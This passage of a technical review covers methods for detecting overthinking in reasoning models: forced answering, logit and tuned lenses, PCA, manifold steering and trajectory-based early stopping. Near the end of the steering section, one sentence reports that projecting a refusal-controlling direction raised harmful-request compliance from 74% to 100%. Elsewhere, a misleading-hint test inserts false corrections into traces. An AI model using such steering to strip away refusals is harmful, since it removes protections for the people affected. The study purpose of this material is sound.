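The model should stop when π(*i*) is at least as large as the value of writing one more step and then choosing optimally.

Ehab and colleagues also show that current-answer accuracy alone isn't enough to decide when to stop. Many early-exit methods stop once an estimate of this accuracy passes a fixed threshold. But if two traces are both at 50%, and one would reach 95% within 200 tokens while the other would stay at 50% for thousands, a threshold treats them identically. Ehab and colleagues prove that even with exact knowledge of the current-answer accuracy, the best fixed threshold can do arbitrarily worse than the best policy. The proof shows that such cases exist but doesn't measure how much thresholds lose on real traces.

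### How often continuing loses a correct answer

Zhou and colleagues measured the gap between the two probabilities using the 1.5B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on MATH-500, with a limit of 4,096 tokens. They forced an answer every 512 tokens and selected the first correct answer in each trace if it came by token 2,048. This gave 379 points, chosen regardless of how the traces ended. They then ran the model four more times from each point, with the original text and the remaining token budget.

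The immediate answer was correct at every point, so any wrong final answer was a loss. Continuing lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 5.2). All four runs kept the correct answer at 348 of the 379 points. At least one run lost it at the other 31, including three where all four did.

The traces that changed from a correct answer to a wrong one were concentrated in a few problems. A separate experiment generated eight new traces for each of 367 harder problems. Of these 2,936 traces, 100 had a correct answer by token 2,048 but ended with a wrong one. Ten problems accounted for 40% of those 100 traces, and five problems had at least five such traces each. If the risk had been the same for every problem, none should have had five or more.

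A real stopping rule couldn't simply gain the 3.6 points, because the selection used the answer key to find places where continuing could only do harm. A rule without the key would also stop traces whose current answers were wrong. These results come from a recent preprint and cover only one small model solving mathematics problems within a short limit.

The measured rate of harmful overthinking, in which a trace reaches a correct answer early but ends with a wrong one, depends on how often the experimenter checks the answer. In a set of 240 traces, checking every 512 tokens revealed five such cases, while checking every 256 tokens revealed seven. Caldarella and colleagues force an answer after every reasoning step, which catches more short-lived correct answers and may explain part of their much higher rates. Zhou and colleagues found no cases on AIME 2024, but only 12 of their 120 traces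 there had an early correct answer, so the true rate among such traces could be as high as about 25%.

Many losses are temporary. In the first set of traces from the 1.5B model on the same 367 problems, 40 changed from a correct forced answer to a wrong one at some point, but most recovered. *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports drops in five models on tasks that included mathematics, science, programming and factual questions. The researchers sampled eight answers at each of several random positions in a trace, and correctness sometimes fell at later positions by more than random variation in the answers would explain. This makes it less likely that such drops are artifacts of sampling or limited to mathematics. But the study follows only one trace per question, so it doesn't establish whether a new run from the same point would show the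 same drop.

### Falling accuracy curves and the traces that remain

Accuracy often falls as traces get longer, but this can happen even when longer reasoning doesn't make any answer worse. The curve usually averages over the traces still running at each length, and that group changes as traces finish. Suppose four traces are running and three currently have correct answers. If two of the correct ones finish, accuracy among the remaining two is 50%, down from 75%, although no answer has changed.

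Zhou and colleagues separate the two effects with an exact identity. Let *A*(*T*) be 1 if a trace's forced answer at length *T* is correct and 0 otherwise, and let *M*(*T*) be its average over the traces still running at *T*. For a later length *T*′, adding and subtracting the earlier accuracy of the traces that will still be running at *T*′ gives

*M*(*T*′) − *M*(*T*) = E[*A*(*T*′) − *A*(*T*) | τ ≥ *T*′] + { E[*A*(*T*) | τ ≥ *T*′] − E[*A*(*T*) | τ ≥ *T*] }

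The term before the braces compares the same traces at two lengths, so it measures how their answers changed. The term in braces compares two groups of traces at the same length, so it measures the effect of some traces finishing. In the example, the first term is 0 and the second is 50 − 75 = −25 points.

Zhou and colleagues applied this to six models on the harder MATH-500 problems, adding up the changes over four intervals between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens:

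| Model | Change in the curve (points) | Change within traces | Change in which traces remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −8.3 | +8.5 | −16.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | −4.4 | +20.0 | −24.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | −2.6 | +7.6 | −10.2 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | −9.3 | +16.6 | −25.9 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning (3.8B) | −7.5 | +9.1 | −16.6 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | +7.1 | +8.7 | −1.7 |

The curve falls for five of the six models, but answers improve within traces for all six, and every 95% interval for that improvement excludes zero. The totals combine four different groups of surviving traces, so +8.5 isn't the gain of any fixed group. In the last interval, the 1.5B model's 151 remaining traces changed by −0.7 points, which is indistinguishable from no change. The totals also subtract losses from repairs, so particular traces could still have been harmed.

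The evidence is weaker at longer lengths. When Zhou and colleagues raised the 1.5B model's limit to 16,384 tokens, the curve fell by 28.6 points between 4,096 tokens and the new limit. The change within traces was +7.9 points, but its interval ran from −4.4 to +21.8, so answers may have become slightly worse between those lengths.

*When More Thinking Hurts* (Zhou, Ling and colleagues, 2026) avoided the selection effect by running every problem at every token budget, adding "Wait" whenever the model tried to finish early. For a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, accuracy on 60 AIME problems fell from 55.8% at 12,000 tokens to 54.9% at 16,000.

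But 0.9 points is about half of one problem. The team reports deterministic decoding, and accuracy in a single run on 60 problems can only change in steps of 1.7 points. Their counts of changed answers don't fit the accuracy figures either. From 12,000 tokens on, they count 79 changes from correct to wrong and 24 from wrong to correct, which would be a net loss of 55 problems out of 60. Their result on GPQA-Diamond is somewhat stronger, with a drop of 2.5 points between 10,000 and 16,000 tokens, or about five of 198 questions. Long reasoning may therefore do some harm in this larger model, although the repeated "Wait" could also be responsible. To rule that out, the team showed that accuracy also falls with length among naturally long traces, but this compares different traces at each length, which brings back the selection effect.

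### The misleading-hint test

Zhou and colleagues also tried to push the 1.5B model away from correct answers. At 90 of the 379 points, they inserted a sentence in which the model seemed to admit an error and gave a wrong answer as the correction. At 60 of these points, the inserted answer was the model's most common wrong answer to that problem, and at the other 30 it was the correct answer plus one.

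When the model was forced to answer immediately after the hint, 32.2% of its answers were correct and 64.4% matched the hint. When it was allowed to continue, 93.6% of its final answers were correct, compared with 94.4% from the same points without the hint. The expected improvement from continuing was therefore about 61 percentage points. A detector that tracked only the drop in the current answer's accuracy might stop the model when continuing would help most. An accurate forecast of the final answer would barely change, so it would not show that the current answer had become wrong.

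Naming a specific wrong answer was essential. When the inserted sentence only claimed that an earlier step was mistaken, 91.7% of immediate answers were still correct. With the misleading hint, the model may have copied the last number it saw, since it had no room to check it. The test shows how strongly current-answer accuracy can depend on the most recent text, but it doesn't show that the model had adopted the wrong answer rather than just repeated it. Errors in the model's own reasoning might also be harder to recover from than an inserted sentence.

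### What to train a detector on

A probe trained on forced answers estimates the current-answer accuracy, and one trained on the outcomes of finished traces estimates the final-answer forecast. Choosing between stopping now and running to the end requires both estimates at the same point, or a direct estimate of their difference. Zabounidis and colleagues train a small add-on to the model to predict the expected accuracy after each of many possible numbers of further tokens. Its prediction for zero further tokens is the current-answer accuracy, and its predictions for larger numbers can show when accuracy would peak before the end of the trace, so that writing one more paragraph is better than either stopping now or finishing.

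A detector of verbose overthinking is meant to flag traces whose current answer is correct and will stay correct. Stopping and continuing are then equally likely to give a correct answer, so stopping saves tokens but can't raise accuracy. This fits the finding by Caldarella and colleagues that reducing verbose overthinking does not reduce harmful overthinking. The detector can lower accuracy when it mistakenly stops a trace before the model has corrected a wrong answer.

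In *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, Dong, Qin and Shah (2026) tuned a learned stopping rule, aiming to keep the questions that full reasoning gets right and early exit gets wrong to at most 5% of all questions. On free-form mathematics with Qwen3 models, the rule saved 10.4 to 17.0 percentage points more tokens than a fixed budget, but accuracy was 2.4 to 2.9 points lower than with full reasoning.

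To raise accuracy, a detector has to stop traces that are about to lose a correct answer, but traces that reach one late are more common. Among the 2,936 traces from the 1.5B model, 100 lost an early correct answer, while 249 had no correct answer by token 2,048 but ended with one. A detector that stopped 80 of those 100 in time would still lower accuracy if it also stopped more than 80 of the 249 before they reached their answers. Even a stopping rule given the correct answers raised accuracy by only about two points in the same study, so for these models the main benefit of stopping early is saving tokens.

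## The logit lens: reading intermediate layers as words

Forced answering shows what a model would answer at a given point, but the experimenter has to interrupt the model and add text. With the logit lens, the experimenter instead looks for the answer in hidden states the model has already computed. The method comes from *interpreting GPT* (nostalgebraist, 2020), a blog post about how GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, arrives at its next token. It needs no training because it reuses the model's output layer.

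### From a hidden state to word probabilities

A model normally turns only the hidden state after its last layer into word probabilities. The logit lens applies the same operations to the state after an earlier layer ℓ:

*p*(ℓ) = softmax(*W* · Norm(*h*(ℓ)))

Here *h*(ℓ) is the hidden state, and Norm is the model's final normalisation, which brings the state to a standard size. *W* is the output matrix, and each row of its weights gives one token's score. Softmax raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum, so the final values add up to 1. The whole calculation is equivalent to skipping every layer after ℓ.

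Suppose a model has only three tokens, "8", "6" and "so", and each hidden state has two numbers. The rows of the output matrix are (2, 0) for "8", (0, 2) for "6" and (1, 1) for "so". If the normalised state after an early layer is (0.2, 1.4), the scores are 0.4, 2.8 and 1.6, and "8" gets a probability of 7%. If the state after a middle layer is (1, 1), all three scores are 2 and "8" gets 33%. If the state after the last layer is (1.4, 0.2), "8" has the highest score, 2.8, and gets 72%.

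The early readings may not make sense. A model could rotate its vectors at every layer and undo the rotations at the end, which would leave its output unchanged but make the lens show nonsense in between. The lens often works because each layer only adds to the vector it receives, which encourages the model to keep the same encoding throughout. In GPT-2, the readings typically went from nonsense or crude guesses in the early layers to a fairly good guess by the middle. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", the top reading was "oreceptor" at one layer and became "oregressive" in later layers.

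### Across layers and across steps

Researchers can apply the lens to every layer at one token, or to the same layer at the end of every reasoning step. The next table shows both for the three-token model, using the three states above. Each cell gives the probability of the correct answer, "8".

| Reasoning step | Early layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| 2 | 7% | 7% | 33% |
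| 3 | 7% | 33% | 72% |
| 4 | 7% | 33% | 72% |
| 5 | 7% | 33% | 72% |

A row shows how the model forms one prediction. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (2026) uses rows to measure effort. It finds the layer at which each token's prediction comes close to the final one, then calculates the share of tokens that settle only in the deep layers. This share can't reveal redundant reasoning, because a step's tokens can be easy or hard to predict whether or not the step is useful.

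A column can reveal redundancy because it shows how the answer's probability changes over the trace. In the last column, the probability of "8" rises until step 3 and then stays high, so steps 4 and 5 either were redundant or checked the answer and confirmed it.

The logit lens can sometimes show the answer before the model writes any reasoning. In an example from *MicroLens* (2026), Gemma-3-4B-it, a small Google model, answers a question whose answer is Canberra. At the question mark, the lens ranks "Canberra" first from layer 27 of 34 onwards. The model writes its reasoning after the question mark, so the reasoning can't have influenced this ranking.

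Readings in the middle of a trace are harder to interpret because the output layer predicts the next token. At the end of a reasoning step, the next token is usually the first word of another sentence, so the answer may have a low probability even if the model could give it on request. An experimenter could add "Therefore, the final answer is" after each step, but the last layer would then give the same probability that forced answering measures. Without the added words, the method works only if the answer can be read from the hidden state of a token well before the answer itself.

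### Misreadings and the tuned lens

When applied to early layers, the logit lens can favour certain words whatever the text. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) measured this bias in GPT-Neo-2.7B, an open-weight model. The study averaged the lens's probabilities for each token over many texts and compared them with the averages from the last layer. For most layers, the gap was 4 to 5 bits. A gap of 4 bits means that, on a geometric average, the lens gives the tokens the model predicts about a sixteenth of the probability that the last layer gives them. If the correct answer to a multiple-choice question is B and the lens favours "B", this bias alone could make the answer's probability high and flat, even without any reasoning.

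Belrose and colleagues also found that in two other models, BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top prediction was often, in more than half of the layers, the token the model had just read. After a step that ends in "8", the lens might show "8" in such a model only because that was the latest token.

Their tuned lens corrects the state before decoding it:

TunedLens(*h*(ℓ)) = LogitLens(*A*(ℓ)*h*(ℓ) + *b*(ℓ))

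The vector *b*(ℓ) approximates the average contribution of the skipped layers, which the logit lens treats as zero. The matrix *A*(ℓ) converts the representation at layer ℓ into the form the output layer uses. Training adjusts both to match the model's own final probabilities rather than the correct answers, so it doesn't reward the tuned lens for learning anything the model doesn't predict. In an example from GPT-Neo-2.7B, the tuned lens gave sensible guesses from early layers, while the logit lens gave none before layer 21. The tuned lens also had much less bias.

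Both lenses predict only the next token, so they can't distinguish between longer answers that begin with the same token. The first-token confidence that Scalena and colleagues measured has the same limitation.

A state can also hold information that the output matrix doesn't pick up. *interpreting GPT* gives an example in which GPT-2 has to repeat the word "plasma" from earlier in the text. The model predicts it correctly, but the lens ranks it low until the very last layers. The model must have kept the word in some other form until then. A low rank is therefore weak evidence that the model has no answer yet.

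Conversely, the lens may read a value that the model no longer needs. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (Liang and Pan, 2026) demonstrated this in a three-layer model that reasons in six internal vectors instead of text. It must multiply two numbers and add 1, then multiply the result by a third number and add 1 again, keeping only the remainder after division by 50 each time. For the inputs 3, 4 and 5, the intermediate value is 13 and the answer is 16. At each of the six positions, the lens gave the intermediate value an average probability between 36% and 71%. Liang and Pan then changed the second input and copied in hidden states from a run with the original input. Copying the state at the first position restored the original answer about 80% of the time, but copying the state at a late position never did, although the lens could still read the value there.

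### What the layers favour just before "Wait"

Du, Gao and colleagues (2026) used the lens across layers to study how a model comes to write "Wait" (*From Latent Signals to Reflection Behavior*). They ran DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen3-4B-Thinking on 200 GSM8K problems and recorded the hidden states just before each "Wait", 535 times for the first model and 1,553 for the second.

They also gave the models each problem with two instructions, one asking for detailed reasoning and the other for concise reasoning. They subtracted the hidden states at the end of one prompt from those at the end of the other, averaged the differences over all problems and applied the lens to the result. In some middle layers, the average difference decoded to words such as "detailed" and "extensive", and the opposite difference to "concise" and "shorter". Du and colleagues conclude that these layers encode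 a thinking budget, roughly how much the model is going to reason.

Together, the two analyses suggest three stages:

| Stage | Layers in the 7B model (of 28) | Layers in the 4B model (of 36) | Typical words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking budget | 8–15 | 11–22 | detailed, concise |
| Turning point or summary | 16–21 | 23–27 | but, however, so, therefore |
| Reflection | 22–27 | 28–35 | Wait, Hmm |

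To test whether the first stage influences the others, Du and colleagues added "Be detailed" or "Be concise" to the prompt. They also steered the model by adding a multiple of the detailed-minus-concise vector to the states in the first group of layers. Pushing towards detail raised the probability of turning-point words relative to summary words in the next group, and made reflection words more likely in the last. Pushing towards concision had the opposite effects. In the 7B model, steering produced the same pattern before 371 uses of "Hmm", and before 731 uses of "Wait" on medical questions.

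The experiments support a causal link from the budget layers to the probability of "Wait". They don't establish that the turning-point words are an intermediate step, because changing an early layer could affect both later groups separately. Testing that would require changing only the middle group and checking whether "Wait" became more or less likely.

The stages may not be specific to reflection either. In GPT-2, the lens showed predictions of all kinds becoming clearer towards the last layers, so "Wait" would probably become clearer too wherever it is the next word. Du and colleagues report no comparison with positions just before other words. They also chose their turning-point and summary words from those the lens ranked highest in the layer where such words stood out most. "But", "Wait" and "Let" are on both the turning-point and reflection lists.

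The study's main limitation for detecting wasted reasoning is that it doesn't distinguish a "Wait" that begins a correction from one that begins an unproductive recheck. A signal that predicts the word could be equally strong before both.

### Dating the answer step by step

In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tracked the probability of a model's answer from step to step to find out when the model settles on it. They tested nine open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on seven sets of mathematics, logic, planning and knowledge questions. Some of the models are ordinary instruction-following models, whose step-by-step text is usually much shorter than a reasoning model's trace.

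At the end of each step, they used the lens to read the probability of the correct answer's token. They counted the model as committed if that probability exceeded 30%, and checked whether the correct answer had already appeared in the text. The two indicators agreed on 61.9% of steps on average. In the clearest cases of disagreement, the lens detected the answer long before the text stated it. For example, a 14B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 was asked which of five students had the highest average speed. The answer, Evelyn, had a probability of 97% from the first step. The model then worked through the speeds in ten more steps, and the probability never moved by more than 3 points at a time.

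Li and colleagues sorted 168,302 such mismatches into overlapping types. In the largest type, which made up 58.0%, the answer's probability barely changes. They call these mismatches "confabulated steps" and interpret them as text written after the model has settled on its answer.

But a step counts as confabulated if there is only a mismatch and a change of less than 2 percentage points. This includes steps where the text has already stated the answer and the lens reading stays at 1% from step to step. Such steps may be common, since about 85% of confabulated steps came from traces in which the lens did not detect the answer at least two steps before the text stated it. In Gemma 3 27B, whose output layer compresses probabilities, every mismatch counted as confabulated because none of the other types could be detected. The 58.0% figure is therefore not a reliable estimate of how many mismatches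 follow an early commitment.

The measure also misses the most familiar kind of redundant reasoning, in which a model writes the correct answer and then rechecks it. If the lens still gives that answer a high probability during the recheck, the two indicators agree, so the recheck isn't counted as a mismatch.

In a closer analysis of 314 traces with 1,704 confabulated steps, the answer's probability averaged 85%, which fits early commitment. Li and colleagues had selected steps where this probability hardly moved, so the answer was unlikely to change. They nevertheless treat the fact that it never changed as evidence that the steps were empty.

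Li and colleagues validated the lens by comparing it with Patchscopes, which copies a hidden state into a second run of the same model and prompts the model to put the state's content into words. Over 8,864 steps, the two methods agreed 75.6% of the time at middle layers. In the other 24.4%, Patchscopes detected the answer and the lens did not. The reverse almost never happened. At the final layers, the methods agreed on 74.7% of steps, and the lens alone detected the answer in only 1.5%. The team concludes that the lens is conservative, meaning that it misses some commitments but rarely detects one that isn't there.

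The middle-layer result could also mean that the logit lens detected nothing in those layers. It would then agree with Patchscopes wherever Patchscopes found nothing, and it would never detect an answer that Patchscopes missed. The team's layer-by-layer results make this plausible, since the answer's probability often rose sharply only near the final layers. They don't report how often both methods detected the answer, which would settle the question. The same question applies to their comparison with a tuned lens, which agreed with the logit lens on at least 99.2% of readings in four tests.

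In a more direct test, Li and colleagues cut each trace at the confabulated step with the highest answer probability and made the model answer. The model was right 7.8 percentage points more often than after a cut at a random step, but only 2.8 points more often than after a cut one or two steps away. The advantage over a nearby cut was about 8 points on two sets of logic and tracking puzzles, and almost zero on MATH-500 and GPQA-Diamond.

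They also kept the full trace but replaced the text of one step with text from another trace. Replacing a confabulated step lowered accuracy by 0.2 points, compared with about 2 points for a neighbouring or random step. The text of confabulated steps thus seems to matter less, but the difference is small because most single steps hardly matter when the rest of the trace is intact. An exception was PrOntoQA, a set of logic problems, where replacing a confabulated step lowered accuracy by 8.8 points.

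Two of the team's examples show how lens readings can mislead about when a model reaches its answer. In one, Qwen2.5-14B derives a lower bound of 16 for an expression, but the lens gives the answer a probability of zero until the next step, where the model writes that the minimum is 16 and the probability jumps to 100%. The lens apparently detected the answer's token but missed the derivation. In the other, Llama 3.1 8B gives the correct option, B, a probability of at least 89% throughout 15 steps, but its written calculation arrives at 0.5 metres per second instead of the correct 1.58. Li and colleagues infer that the model "knows" the answer while its text computes something else. A lucky guess or a bias towards the letter B would produce the same readings. Lens readings from questions with other correct options could help rule out the bias.

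Lens readings also failed to separate faithful from unfaithful reasoning in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), where the answer's score differed by only 0.017 on average.

A program that monitors a model live could not use this measure as it stands, because it doesn't have the correct answer. It could instead track the model's leading candidate, which would also show when the model has settled on a wrong answer. But it would first have to find that candidate among tens of thousands of tokens, most of which aren't answers. A trained probe avoids this search because it can predict whether the model has settled on an answer without identifying the answer.

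## Principal components and the path of hidden states

The logit lens translates a hidden state into the model's vocabulary, but researchers can also compare hidden states with each other directly. For example, they can test whether states from long, hesitant traces are separated from states from short ones, or whether the states stop changing as the model reasons. Each state holds thousands of numbers, so many of these studies first reduce it to a few, usually with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of states varies most.

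### How PCA works

Suppose a model's hidden states hold only two numbers, and a researcher has collected four of them: (6, 5), (2, 1), (5, 2) and (3, 4). Their mean is (4, 3). Subtracting it from each state leaves (2, 2), (−2, −2), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The next step is to compute the covariance matrix of these *N* centred states:

*C* = (1 / (*N* − 1)) Σ *x* *x*ᵀ

Here *C* has 10/3 in both diagonal positions and 2 in the other two. The principal components are its eigenvectors, the directions that the matrix stretches without turning. Each eigenvalue is the variance along its eigenvector. The variance is 16/3 along (0.71, 0.71) and 4/3 along (0.71, −0.71), so the first component accounts for 80% of the total.

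To project a centred state onto a component, the researcher multiplies their matching entries and adds the results. On the first component, the four states become about 2.8, −2.8, 0 and 0. The last two states, originally (5, 2) and (3, 4), were 2.8 apart but now have the same value. If one came from a redundant step and the other from a productive one, the researcher could not tell them apart using the first component alone.

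PCA uses no labels, so it ranks directions only by how much the states vary along them. The largest variation may reflect position in the trace, the problem's topic, or formatting such as equations and line breaks. Redundancy could lie along a direction with little variance.

### The manifold steering study

In *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Models via Manifold Steering*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used PCA to refine a direction that they associate with overthinking. They had each model answer a sample of mathematics questions five times. The redundant set contains questions whose five responses all exceeded 16,000 tokens and had many hesitation words, such as "wait" and "alternatively". The concise set contains questions whose five responses all stayed under 1,000 tokens and had no such words.

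They then recorded the hidden state at the last token of the input, before the model had written any reasoning. In the 7B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the two sets overlapped in the early layers and separated in the middle and late ones. This compares questions rather than useful and redundant steps. A question that takes more than 16,000 tokens five times in a row is probably much harder than one that never reaches 1,000, so the separation may reflect difficulty.

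The overthinking direction *r* is the mean state of the redundant set minus the mean state of the concise set, scaled to length 1. During generation, Huang and colleagues subtracted part of each state's component along it, at every layer and token:

*h*′ = *h* − α(*r* · *h*)*r*

Setting α = 0.3 removes 30% of the component, and α = 1 removes all of it. On MATH-500, raising α at first shortened the 7B model's responses, but the effect soon levelled off. Beyond α = 1.5, the responses grew almost back to their original length. Some of this text was no longer reasoning. For example, when asked what power of 4 equals 8, the steered model wrote a 1 followed by a long run of zeros.

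Huang and colleagues attribute the rebound to interference. They argue that the difference between the two means combines an overthinking direction with an unrelated one, and that strong steering along the unrelated part damages other abilities. Another possible cause is that strong steering pushes the states into regions where the model doesn't normally operate. The component that remains along *r* is (1 − α)(*r* · *h*), so at α = 1.5 it has half its original size and the opposite sign.

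To remove the interference, the team ran PCA on the states from both sets. The first ten components held over 70% of the variance, although each state of the 7B model has 3,584 numbers. They treat these ten directions as an approximation of a low-dimensional manifold, a small region of the full space in which the states mostly lie. They then projected the steering direction onto it:

*r*′ = *U* *U*ᵀ *r*

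The columns of *U* are the components they kept, and they rescaled the result to length 1. In the two-number example, keeping only the first component would turn a difference of (3, 1) into (2, 2) and discard the remainder, (1, −1).

With the projected direction, responses kept getting shorter as α rose. At α = 0.5 the 7B model used 77.1% fewer tokens on MATH-500, but accuracy had begun to fall, so the team settled on 0.3. That setting gave these results for the 7B model:

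| Question set | Accuracy without steering | Accuracy with steering | Tokens without steering | Tokens with steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 87.5% | 87.6% | 1,143 | 440 |
| MATH-500 | 88.2% | 88.4% | 3,824 | 2,239 |
| AMC 2023 | 87.5% | 87.5% | 5,871 | 4,440 |
| AIME 2024 | 50.0% | 53.3% | 10,784 | 8,457 |

Across four distilled models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, steering cut tokens by 41% to 71% on GSM8K and by 11% to 22% on AIME. The direction came from mathematics questions, but it also cut tokens by 12% to 27% on programming and graduate-level science questions. The accuracy changes on AIME are mostly too small to interpret, since 3.3 points is one problem out of 30. The 8B model's accuracy rose from 33.3% to 50.0%, but two competing methods also raised it to 46.7%, so the run without steering probably scored low by chance.

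The steering works, but the evidence for an overthinking manifold is weaker. The team pooled both sets before running PCA, so if the two means were far apart, the direction between them would be among the top principal components. Their formula also distributes the noise in the estimated direction across components in proportion to the variance of the states. If ten components account for 70% of the variance, they also account for 70% of the expected squared noise, and the projection removes only the remaining 30%. Using more questions would reduce the noise in every component.

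When Huang and colleagues applied the same projection to a direction that controls refusals in another model, the share of harmful requests the model complied with rose from 74% to 100%. Projection may therefore make steering directions cleaner regardless of the behaviour they control.

Steering in the opposite direction made the 7B model hesitate and recheck repeatedly, which strengthens the case that the direction influences how long a model deliberates. This doesn't establish that a state's position along the direction shows whether the current step is redundant, since the value might be high throughout a hard problem, including at necessary steps.

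### Clusters in two-dimensional plots

In *CATS*, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three distilled models write ten solutions to each of 1,000 GSM8K problems and took the shortest correct solution to each problem as the concise one. A larger model sorted the others into six kinds of redundancy, including repetition, over-elaboration and logical drift. In a plot of layer 15 of the 7B model, the concise solutions lie apart from all six kinds, which looks like direct evidence that a detector could distinguish concise from redundant reasoning.

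The plot uses t-SNE, a method that arranges points on a plane so that close neighbours stay close. t-SNE doesn't preserve the distances between groups, and with some settings it can produce clusters from data that has none.

Zhang and Wang say the states come from the last token of the input sequence, which raises a more basic concern. If the input is only the problem, all ten solutions to it share the same state at that token, because a hidden state can't depend on later text. Concise and redundant solutions to the same problem therefore could not separate. If the input also includes the finished solution, the clusters might reflect its length or closing words. A more convincing test would train a classifier on the full states and apply it to new problems, using solutions of similar length.

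### A trace as a path

To follow one trace over time, a researcher can take the hidden state at the end of each reasoning step, project all of them onto the same components and join the points in order. Let *x*(1), …, *x*(*J*) be the points and ξ(*j*) = *x*(*j* + 1) − *x*(*j*) the move from one to the next. Four quantities describe the shape of the path:

- path length: ℓ = |ξ(1)| + … + |ξ(*J* − 1)|
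- net displacement: δ = |*x*(*J*) − *x*(1)|
- displacement ratio: *Q* = δ / ℓ
- reversals: the number of times ξ(*j*) · ξ(*j* + 1) is negative, so that a move goes partly back along the previous one

The next table applies them to three invented paths along a single component.

| Pattern | Positions | Path length | Net displacement | Ratio | Reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 | 8 | 8 | 1 | 0 |
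| Settling | 0, 5, 7, 8, 8 | 8 | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| Circling | 0, 4, 1, 4, 1 | 13 | 1 | 0.08 | 3 |

Circling has a low ratio and many reversals. Settling has the same summary values as steady progress and can be distinguished only by its shrinking moves. A model whose path stops moving may have settled on a wrong answer, and one whose path circles may be about to find its mistake.

Projecting hidden states onto a few principal components distorts their path. The states can appear still in the plot while they change along other components. Even a random walk in many dimensions looks like a smooth curve on its first two principal components, so a smooth path isn't evidence of orderly reasoning.

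### GLOBE and the path of the text

*GLOBE* (Peng, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses reversals and the displacement ratio to stop models during generation. It computes both from vectors that a separate embedding model produces for each completed segment of the trace, so it needs no access to the reasoning model's hidden states or other activations. It can serve as a text-only baseline for similar measures on hidden states. Earlier work cited in the paper follows hidden states through a trace, but uses them to choose among several sampled traces rather than to stop one.

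They scale every vector to length 1, which places all the points on a sphere. The shape of the path then depends only on *S*(*a*, *b*), the cosine similarity between segments *a* and *b*. A reversal occurs when

*S*(*j*, *j* + 1) + *S*(*j* + 1, *j* + 2) − *S*(*j*, *j* + 2) − 1 < 0

GLOBE relies on trial answers until the path has four reversals. When the model writes "Wait" or "Actually", or when the closing marker is among its five most probable next tokens, GLOBE generates a short answer in a separate branch. It stops the reasoning if the model is confident enough in that answer. After the fourth reversal, GLOBE generates no more trial answers, and it stops the reasoning once the path has at least eight reversals and a displacement ratio of 0.14 or lower.

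Peng and colleagues tested this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-12B-it, using a broader range of tasks than most studies: common-sense questions, role play, GSM8K, tool calling and agent memory. Early stopping cut output tokens by 49.7% on average, with a mean score of 80.58%, compared with 80.04% for full reasoning. For Qwen on GSM8K, it corrected 29.8% of full reasoning's errors and made 0.94% of its correct answers wrong. Because full reasoning gets about 97% of these problems right, the gains and losses each come to roughly 1% of all problems and cancel out.

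The reversal count may largely measure the length of the reasoning. Suppose every segment contains something new and any two segments have the same similarity, *s*. The expression above then equals *s* − 1, which is negative for *s* below 1, so every move after the first counts as a reversal. The displacement ratio is 1 / (*J* − 1). After ten segments there are eight reversals and the ratio is 0.11, so GLOBE would stop the model although it hadn't repeated anything. Sentences about the same problem could well come close to this pattern.

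The ratio condition seems to help, since average accuracy on three of the tasks fell by 1.2 points for Qwen and 4.4 for Gemma without it. But the ratio also tends to fall as a trace gets longer, because no two points on the sphere can be more than 2 apart. Comparing the method with a rule that stops after a fixed number of segments would show how much the geometry adds, but the main comparison doesn't include such a rule.

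Another result makes the path rule look more valuable than it is. When Peng and colleagues removed the rule but kept the trial answers, Gemma's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 95.1% to 62.2% and its output grew from 717 to 3,877 tokens. They attribute the loss to reasoning that did not finish within the token limit. Yet without early stopping, the same model scored 94.3% with 1,382 tokens. The unfinished reasoning was therefore probably a side effect of the trial-answer procedure or its implementation, and in this case the path rule was mostly correcting for that side effect.

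### The length of a hidden state

Scaling vectors to length 1 discards their original length, or norm:

‖*h*‖ = √(*h*₁² + *h*₂² + … + *h*_d²)

The norm of a hidden state is its length as a vector, so the state (3, 4) has a norm of 5. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Tell-Tale Norm* that the norm indicates how intensely a model is reasoning. They trained sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few features from a large learned set. They then compared responses with and without written reasoning, and labelled the features whose activity rose most with reasoning "reasoning features".

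Their theorem says that, under certain assumptions, the total rise in these features is proportional, within constant bounds, to

√(‖*h*_think‖² − ‖*h*_non‖²)

where the two vectors are the average states with and without reasoning. The argument is essentially Pythagoras's theorem. If the ordinary content of a state has length 12 and reasoning adds a perpendicular part of length 5, the new norm is 13, and √(169 − 144) recovers the 5. But a perpendicular part of the same length that encoded topic or formatting would raise the norm just as much.

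In three Qwen3 models and one Llama model, the norm had a rank correlation of 0.84 to 0.88 with the activity of the reasoning features. Zhang and colleagues calculated this across layers, and both quantities rise steeply in the last quarter of the layers. The correlation is therefore weak evidence that the norm tracks changes between reasoning steps at a fixed layer, as a redundancy detector would need it to. The norm also had a correlation of 0.52 to 0.67 with the model's uncertainty about the next token, but a model can be uncertain both at a useful decision and during aimless rechecking.

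Shrinking high-norm states in the late layers of Qwen3-14B to a tenth of their size reduced accuracy far more than doing the same to the states of randomly chosen tokens. This suggests that the high-norm states matter, but the comparison is uneven because dividing by ten removes 90 units from a state of norm 100 and only 18 from one of norm 20.

Zhang and colleagues also used the norm to improve answers. They passed high-norm states through the same layer again, added earlier high-norm states to the current one, or picked the candidate response with the highest total norm. Scores rose by 4.51% on average in relative terms, and by 9.13% on difficult tasks such as AIME.

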